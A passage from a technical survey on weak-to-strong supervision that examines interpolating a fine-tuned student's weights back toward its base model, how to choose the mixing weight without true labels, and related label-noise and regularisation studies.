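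The researchers also compared three ways of training GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the model's scores on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, when Llama 2 7B was the supervisor. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10.

| Training answers | Content | Pirate voice |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-3.5-Turbo, itself trained on the supervisor's answers | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| The supervisor's answers plus GPT-4o-mini's own | 7.92 | 2.38 |
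| New answers from GPT-4o-mini after it saw examples from the supervisor | 7.33 | 7.99 |

The second row is the closest to interpolation, because the model's own answers pull the student back toward its starting point. It has better content than the first row but much less of the voice, and this held for all four supervisors on both sets of test questions. Mixing weights would probably produce a similar tradeoff, with the best content near α = 0. If the score required both good content and the right voice, accuracy could peak at an intermediate α. The third row is evidence that one model can do well on both, so the task itself doesn't require the tradeoff.

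Somerstep and colleagues also tested training on biographies of 52 famous women that contained deliberate errors. This training lowered the accuracy score from 8.97 to 7.80 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 8.76 to 6.81 for GPT-4o-mini. These figures probably overstate the damage to new answers, because the test asked about the same 52 women. The experiment also used corrupted text instead of a weak model's natural mistakes. The researchers had no access to the weights of either GPT model, so they couldn't have interpolated between the base and fine-tuned versions.

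A mathematical model by Somerstep and colleagues helps explain why tasks might differ. In it, the starting model blends several ways of answering, and the task calls for only one. The share that the starting model already gives to the right one is a. The supervisor uses only this way of answering, but imperfectly, and b measures how close it comes to perfect, which is 1. The researchers prove a lower bound on the error of students pulled back toward the starting model, and conclude that such students generally do poorly.

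But doing poorly doesn't rule out beating both ends. With plenty of data, these students lie on the interpolation path, so the earlier error-overlap condition applies. For the simple case of two ways of answering, and a supervisor whose weight vector has the same length as the correct one, the squared errors are proportional to

$$\text{start: } 2(1-a)^2, \qquad \text{student: } 2(1-b), \qquad \text{overlap: } (1-a)(1-b).$$

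A mixture then beats both the starting model and the student when 1 − b is less than 2(1 − a). When b = 0.8, the student's error is 0.4. If a = 0.5, the starting model's error is 0.5, and a mixture at α = 0.57 cuts the error to 0.27. If a = 0.9, the starting model's error is 0.02, and no mixture improves on it. Chat models rarely talk like pirates, so a is low for that task, and a mixture could help if the score counts both voice and content. For school mathematics, a is probably close to 1, which would make the starting model the best choice.

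### Which mistakes the supervisor teaches

The earlier experiment with science questions compared random mistakes with ones the student could easily imitate. Burns and colleagues also tried other kinds of mistakes on their language datasets. Each time, they flipped enough true labels to match a weak model's error rate, but the students' results varied widely.

Students trained on randomly flipped labels often kept improving throughout training, while students trained on a weak model's real mistakes often overfitted. Students overfitted much faster when the wrong labels were on the longest questions, since length is an easy cue to learn.

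Random flips therefore leave little for interpolation to correct, at least when there is plenty of training data. Interpolation looks more promising for the length-based errors. The student learns them almost immediately, and in the earlier linear example interpolation did better than early stopping on mistakes of that kind. If the base model doesn't use length in the same way, its errors should overlap little with the student's. However, the student may follow such an easy cue very confidently. Then α would have to fall far before the wrong answers changed, and the student might lose much of its skill first.

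Burns and colleagues also put the wrong labels on the questions that a model trained on correct labels was least sure about. The base model is probably unsure about these too, so moving toward it should correct few of the resulting errors. In another version, they put the wrong labels on the questions that the model trained on correct labels answered correctly with the most confidence. The base model probably knows more of these answers, so interpolation should help more.

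In the most extreme test, every question included the supervisor's answer, written as a comment that the speaker thinks the proposed answer is correct or incorrect. The student could then match its supervisor just by copying the comment. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

Surprisingly, a student this bad could be a good candidate for interpolation. Suppose it always gives the supervisor's answer with log-odds of 3, or about 95% confidence, and the base model ignores the comment. If raw scores mix linearly, the mixture overrules the supervisor whenever the base model's log-odds for the other answer exceed

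$$\frac{3\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

As α falls, the mixture first adopts the base model's most confident disagreements with the supervisor, which are the most likely to be right. If the supervisor is 80% accurate, the log-odds that its answer is correct are ln 4, or about 1.39. Setting the threshold to this value gives α = 0.32, so the mixture would overrule the supervisor only when the base model is more than 80% sure of the other answer. By Bayes' rule, this is the best choice if the base model's confidence is accurate and the two models make independent errors. The advantage would shrink or disappear if the base model also tended to agree with the comment, which an experimenter could check at α = 0.

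The number of possible answers also matters. In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) compared image classifiers trained on labels from other networks with classifiers trained on random errors at the same rate. Most training methods did worse with the networks' mistakes on tasks with two classes, but better on a task with 100 classes. The researchers suggest that with two classes, the networks' mistakes fall on borderline images and blur the distinction the student needs to learn. With many classes, in their view, the networks mostly confuse similar things, such as two kinds of mammal, which does less harm than calling a mammal a vehicle.

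This fits the earlier experiment on 67 kinds of indoor scene, where another network's mistakes did less harm than random ones. It also means results from yes/no language tasks may not apply to chess, where the supervisor can make many different wrong moves.

Gu and colleagues also found that pretraining on ordinary photographs made cat and dog classifiers more robust to wrong labels, but didn't improve accuracy on medical images, which look very different from those photographs. Similarly, the base model's knowledge should help a mixture only if that knowledge is relevant to the task.

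### Do the supervisor and the base model know different things?

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures how much two models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. For plain yes/no answers, the measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where c_obs is how often the two models agree and c_exp is how often they would agree if their errors were independent. The full version also uses the models' probabilities.

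Even with both models' accuracies fixed, interpolation could correct fewer of the supervisor's errors if the base model agrees with the supervisor more often. In the experiment, the base model was right 75.1% of the time on average and the supervisor 79.2%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 65% of questions, and the base model would be right on 75% of the supervisor's mistakes. If they instead agreed on 80% of questions, κ would be about 0.43, and the base model would be right on only 38% of the supervisor's mistakes, so it could correct about half as many.

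Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students improved more over their untrained versions when the supervisor and the base model were less similar. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85. Much of this came from the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the base model. Controlling for that gap reduced the correlation to −0.35, which means similarity accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation. This is decent evidence that the two models have often learned different things and that the student benefits from the difference, though a correlation can't prove the cause.

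The implications for interpolation are less clear. Fine-tuning may already have combined the two models' knowledge, which would leave less for a mixture to add. A large improvement also makes the student harder for a mixture to beat. The experiment also used the confidence loss, so plain training might give a different result. Comparing the base model's errors with the trained student's would be more useful for interpolation.

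The same study examined 130 language models and found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy. If this continues, base models may become less able to correct their supervisors. But the study compared models of similar accuracy from different developers, so the trend may be weaker when the supervisor is much less capable than the student.

### Expected curves

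| Task | Model before training on weak labels | Type of error | Expected curve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no language tasks, small base model | Poor when prompted | A weak model's mistakes | Mostly flat, or rising toward the student | Ends measured, curve predicted |
| Yes/no language tasks, 7–9 billion parameters | 75.1% on average, against 82.5% for the student | A weak model's mistakes | Rises toward the student, perhaps with a small peak near it | Ends measured with the confidence loss, curve predicted |
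| Yes/no language tasks, largest base models | Often close to fine-tuning when given solved examples | A weak model's mistakes | Best chance of an interior peak on these tasks | Ends measured, curve predicted |
| Chess, much weaker supervisor | Sometimes better than the student | A weak model's moves | Rises toward the base model, perhaps all the way to α = 0 | Ends measured, curve predicted |
| Chatbot preferences | No meaningful score, probably near 50% | A weak model's preferences | Rises toward the student | Student measured, base end and curve predicted |
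| School mathematics, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Often better than the student | Wrong worked solutions | Highest at or near α = 0 | Ends measured, curve predicted |
| Pirate voice, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Better content than the student, but no pirate voice | Factual errors in the right voice | Content improves toward α = 0 while the voice fades | Ends measured, curve predicted |
| Wrong labels on the longest questions | Depends on the dataset | A simple cue | Interior peak if the base model doesn't share the cue and the student isn't too confident | Training measured, curve predicted |

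## How can the mixing weight be chosen when the truth is unknown?

The best mixing weight α could lie anywhere from 0 to 1 depending on the task, and a developer without true labels can't measure accuracy at each weight to find it. Choosing the α whose model best matches held-out labels from the supervisor tends to select the student even when a mixture is more accurate.

### Checking against the supervisor's own labels

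In the earlier notation, a model's agreement with held-out weak labels is qR + (1 − q)W, and its accuracy on yes/no questions is qR + (1 − q)(1 − W). Repeating a supervisor's mistake therefore raises agreement by as much as it lowers accuracy. The table extends the earlier invented example of recovery, with an 80% accurate supervisor.

| α | R | W | Agreement with weak labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
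| 0 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.945 | 0.55 | 86.6% | 84.6% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 88.0% | 84.0% |

From α = 0.7 to α = 1, accuracy falls by 1.4 points while agreement with the weak labels rises by 4.6. Choosing α by this agreement would select a mixture only if lowering α from 1 raised R by more than it lowered W.

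Filtering out doubtful labels doesn't solve the problem. *Trust Functions* uses a model's internal activations to predict which weak labels are correct. Even a perfect filter would leave only items the supervisor got right, so a developer who tested on them would be measuring R, which is also highest at α = 1 in the table. To find the peak, the developer also needs the right answers to questions the supervisor got wrong. On a yes/no task, the developer could get these by reversing the labels that a reliable filter rejects.

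Validation on wrong labels does work when the mistakes are random. If each label is wrong with probability 1 − q regardless of the question, a model with accuracy a agrees with the labels at a rate of

$$(1-q) + (2q-1)\,a,$$

which rises with a whenever q is above one half. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove a version for any number of classes. They assume that the chance of each wrong label depends only on the true class, and that the correct label is the most common one within each class. A perfectly accurate classifier then has the highest possible agreement with the labels, and that agreement equals the labels' own accuracy.

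If the assumption held, no model could agree with an 80% accurate supervisor on more than 80% of new questions, apart from sampling error. But the students trained by Burns and colleagues often exceeded the limit set by their supervisors' accuracy, so weak models' mistakes aren't random in the way the assumption requires.

A developer who compares models on noisy labels can choose the worse one. In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021), one image classifier scored 46.5% on noisy validation labels and 65.8% on the true labels, while another scored 45.9% and 69.9%. For student language models, the closest evidence is the earlier early-stopping result, where stopping on weak labels gave a PGR about 10 points lower than stopping on true labels, though some of that gap is luck in picking the best test score.

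An experimenter could measure the bias on this path with a design from *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), which reports the best test accuracy during training, the average over the last few epochs, and the test accuracy at the epoch chosen using noisy validation labels. The equivalents here are the accuracies of the best mixture, the student, and the mixture chosen using weak labels.

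Another idea is to lower α until agreement with the weak labels falls to the supervisor's estimated accuracy, since a perfect model would agree exactly that often. In the theory of *From Linear to Nonlinear*, the early-stopped student that fits every correct training label fits none of the flipped ones. But an imperfect model can reach the same agreement by fitting some wrong labels and missing some correct ones. In the table, agreement falls to 80% near α = 0.58, where accuracy is about 84%, no better than the student's.

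### Using a fixed value

A developer can avoid validation by fixing α in advance. Based on models trained on correct labels, Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the task. The assumption is that the best value, α*, is rarely far from 0.5.

If the loss is squared error and scores change linearly along the path, the error curve is a parabola with its minimum at α*. A mixture therefore beats the student (α = 1) whenever α lies between 2α* − 1 and 1. Fixing α = 0.5 helps only if α* is below 0.75, while α = 0.9 helps whenever α* is below 0.95.

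| Best value, α* | Share of the possible improvement at α = 0.5 | Share at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92% | 27% |
| 0.73 | about 30% | about 60% |
| 0.9 | worse than the student | 100% |

Moving the weights slightly back toward the base model is the safer choice if the student is much better than the base model, as on most of the yes/no tasks. It recovers little of the lost performance if the student is worse, as in some of the chess results.

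### Buying a few true labels

Suppose experts can give true answers to some questions at great expense. The developer wants to know whether one mixture, fixed in advance, beats the student. Both models answer the same questions, and on 10% of them one is right and the other wrong. If the mixture is 2 points more accurate, it alone is right on 6% of questions and the student alone is right on 4%. The number of labels needed is about

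$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\times\frac{0.10-0.02^2}{0.02^2}\approx 1{,}950.$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point difference. A 1-point difference needs about 7,800 labels. The earlier estimate was that a mixture could regain 1.5 to 2.9 points on an average language task. Even if the mixture regained all of that, detecting the gain would take roughly 3,500 labels for 1.5 points or 900 for 2.9 points.

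On yes/no tasks, most of these labels are unnecessary. If both models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the true label can't show which model is better. The developer can run both models on 2,000 unlabelled questions and pay the experts to label only the 200 or so on which the models disagree.

*All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to many candidate models at once. Its method starts by treating every model as equally likely to be the best. It then repeatedly selects the item whose label should reduce the uncertainty most, obtains that label, and raises the probability of the models that got the item right. It needs only the models' answers, not their probabilities or weights. Across 18 collections of models, it cut the number of labels needed to find the best model by up to 94% compared with the strongest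 alternative. Neighbouring mixtures may be harder to tell apart than the varied models in those collections. The labelled items also aren't a random sample, so accuracy on them doesn't estimate accuracy on the whole task.

Estimating α* can take fewer labels than proving that a mixture is better. Let f0(x) and f1(x) be the base model's and student's scores, let d(x) = f1(x) − f0(x), and write the true answer y as +1 or −1. For squared error and linear mixing,

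$$\alpha^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}[y\,d(x)]-\mathbb{E}[f_0(x)\,d(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[d(x)^2]}.$$

Unlabelled questions are enough to calculate everything needed to find the α with the lowest squared error, except the average of y·d(x). In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study the related problem of choosing among linear students trained by several supervisors. Applied to two fixed models, their bound implies that estimating the average of y·d(x) from n true labels adds at most 1/n to the expected squared error. With 1,000 labels, that is at most 0.001, compared with an error of 1 for scoring every question 0. However, the α with the lowest squared error may not have the highest accuracy, and a deep network's scores may not change linearly as its weights are interpolated.

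The developer could train on the true labels instead of using them to choose α. Li and Cai find that, in their linear model, weak supervision keeps its advantage only while there are few true labels relative to the complexity of the task.

Each of these uses assumes that the labelled questions resemble the ones the developer cares about. Experts may be able to answer only the easier questions, where the supervisor is usually right, and an α chosen on those would be too high for the hard ones. The automated search by Wen and colleagues avoided this problem because its agents received scores based on hidden true labels.

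### Why the best of many scores is too high

A small trusted set worsens the earlier problem of picking the best of many noisy scores. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026) describes a model for finding fashion images. Its developers tested ten values of α, including both ends, on their evaluation benchmarks and chose the one with the largest worst-case margin over two baselines. They argue that the risk of overfitting is minimal because α is a single number and both ends are fixed.

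Neighbouring mixtures give similar answers, so comparing ten of them doesn't provide ten independent chances of a lucky score, but choosing the best score still introduces some bias. Suppose nine mixtures are all as accurate as the student, and the developer tests them on 500 questions. If answers change at a steady rate along the path, each change is equally likely to fix an error or introduce one, and the mixture furthest from the student differs on 10% of questions, the best score will on average be about 0.9 points above the student's. If all nine differed from the student that much and their errors were independent, the gap would be about 2.1 points.

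### Borrowing a value from tasks with known answers

The developer might instead find the best α on a task that people can check, then use the same value on the target task. This assumes that the base model has about as much knowledge of one task as the other, and that the weak supervisors for the two tasks make similar kinds of mistakes.

Burns and colleagues provide some evidence on how well settings transfer. They tuned their methods on smaller models and only 8 of the 22 language datasets, and held out the full GPT-4 model and the other datasets. The confidence loss still improved results on most datasets, often by a large amount. Methods transferred much less well between kinds of task. Training a chain of increasingly large students helped on chess, but in early tests it gave only small gains on language tasks and none on chatbot preferences.

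Building a practice version of the real task can give a closer match. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024) does this for a different problem, in which a model needs a correction for classes missing from its fine-tuning data. The researchers hide some of the classes in that data, fine-tune on the rest, and choose the correction that balances accuracy on both groups. They repeat this with three different splits, then apply the chosen correction to the real model.

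For weak labels, the practice version would use questions that people can answer reliably. A small model would label them, a copy of the base model would learn from those labels, and the best α could be found by checking against the true answers. However, the small model's mistakes may differ from people's. If the base model has already absorbed people's mistakes from its pretraining text, its errors will overlap more with the real student's than with the practice student's. Moving back toward the base model will then help the real student less than it helped the practice student, so the α chosen in practice will be too low.

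### Signals from the models themselves

Confidence and consistency can be measured without true labels, but neither can identify the best mixing weight without a further assumption. Suppose the student and a mixture disagree on 100 yes/no questions. We can't tell from their outputs whether the mixture is right on 60 of them or on 40. Li and Cai prove a version of this for choosing how to weight two supervisors. They construct two cases with identical unlabelled data and identical students. The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one case and the reverse in the other, so no rule that uses only unlabelled data can choose correctly in both.

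The most obvious confidence rule, picking the α with the largest average margin, fails for a simpler reason. If scores change linearly with α, then on every question where the base model and student disagree, the score passes through zero at some α between the two models. The average margin is therefore always largest at one of the two ends, so the rule would never select a mixture over both original models.

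*DaWin* (2024) instead uses each model's confidence to set a separate α for each input. In its pilot study on image classifiers, the best α varied considerably between images, even within ImageNet, and the models' relative uncertainty tracked which one gave the correct answer more probability. A separate α for each input could favor the base model only where it is more likely to be right, which a single α can't do. But each input then needs its own averaged network unless the developer groups similar inputs. The method also assumes that the more confident model is more often right, but training on weak labels can make a student repeat its supervisor's mistakes with high confidence.

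To choose α with a consistency test, one would ask each question in several wordings and pick the value whose answers change least. This could catch errors that depend on phrasing, but a student that has learned to prefer long answers will prefer them in every wording. Shi and colleagues' consistency filter worked well, but they used it to select labels, not a mixing weight.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) tests susceptibility, a measure that uses unlabelled data to estimate how prone a network is to memorising wrong labels. Susceptibility tracked true test accuracy more closely than a noisy validation set did, especially when the set was small and many labels were wrong. It might help detect a student that has memorised its supervisor's random errors. Systematic errors are harder to detect this way, because the student can learn them as a general rule without memorising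 individual examples.

### Penalties during training

Interpolation limits the effects of fine-tuning after training, whereas early stopping or a penalty for moving away from the base model limits them during training. With a penalty, the developer must also choose its strength, β. Trying a new β requires another training run, while trying a new mixing weight, α, only requires averaging the two sets of weights and testing the result. The developer can also change α at any time if both sets of weights are still available. The advantage of a penalty is that training determines which changes are kept.

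*Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh, 2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a model that finds videos matching a text description. The base model is good at recognising scenes but often confuses a clip with the same clip played backwards. Plain training on examples where playback direction matters reduced this confusion but made ordinary search worse. The table gives scores in percent, averaged over three training runs.

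| Model | Ordinary search | Search with reversed clips added | Choosing between a clip and its reverse | Opposite actions in an unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, α = 0 | 58.4 | 55.5 | 62.8 | 61.7 |
| α = 0.25 | 59.1 | 59.2 | 66.2 | 65.9 |
| α = 0.5 | 58.9 | 61.0 | 68.5 | 68.6 |
| α = 0.75 | 57.5 | 60.5 | 69.2 | 70.4 |
| Plain training, α = 1 | 54.7 | 57.8 | 68.7 | 71.4 |
| Full method | 58.4 | 63.2 | 72.0 | 72.4 |

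The best interpolation weight α is different in every column, which is further reason to doubt that one fixed value suits all tasks.

The full method adds two terms to plain training. A "keep loss" penalises the model for representing a clip or description differently from the base model. A "pair loss" pushes each clip's representation away from that of its reversed copy. To separate their effects, Oyama and colleagues trained a model with the pair loss but without the keep loss, then interpolated it back toward the base model. When the two models performed equally well at ordinary search, the interpolated model came within one point of the full method on four measures of direction. Using the keep loss therefore gave about the same result in one training run as interpolating after training without it.

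When both used the same ordinary search, the full method beat the interpolated plain model by 2.4 to 3.9 points on those four measures. That advantage came from the pair loss, so it isn't evidence that penalties work better than interpolation. On a fifth test, whose queries had appeared in training, the plain model at α = 0.5 scored slightly higher than the full method, 53.4 against 51.9.

The choice of what to penalise also mattered. Without the pair loss, ordinary search scored 56.6 with a penalty on distance from the starting weights and 58.1 with a moderate keep loss, even though the keep loss let the weights move much further. Across 28 variants, including interpolated models, the ordinary search score had a correlation of 0.92 with the similarity between the model's representations and the base model's.

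Oyama and colleagues had no separate validation set, so they chose both α and β using test results. The exact strength of the keep loss mattered little, since with every β of 3 or more that they tried, the model scored within 0.7 points of the base model on ordinary search.

Their training labels didn't come from a weaker model, so the penalty was used to preserve an old ability, not to keep the student from learning a supervisor's mistakes. With weak labels, holding the student to the base model's answers would preserve the base model's errors along with its knowledge. Choosing β on held-out weak labels would also favour too weak a penalty, because a student with a weaker penalty can copy its supervisor more closely.
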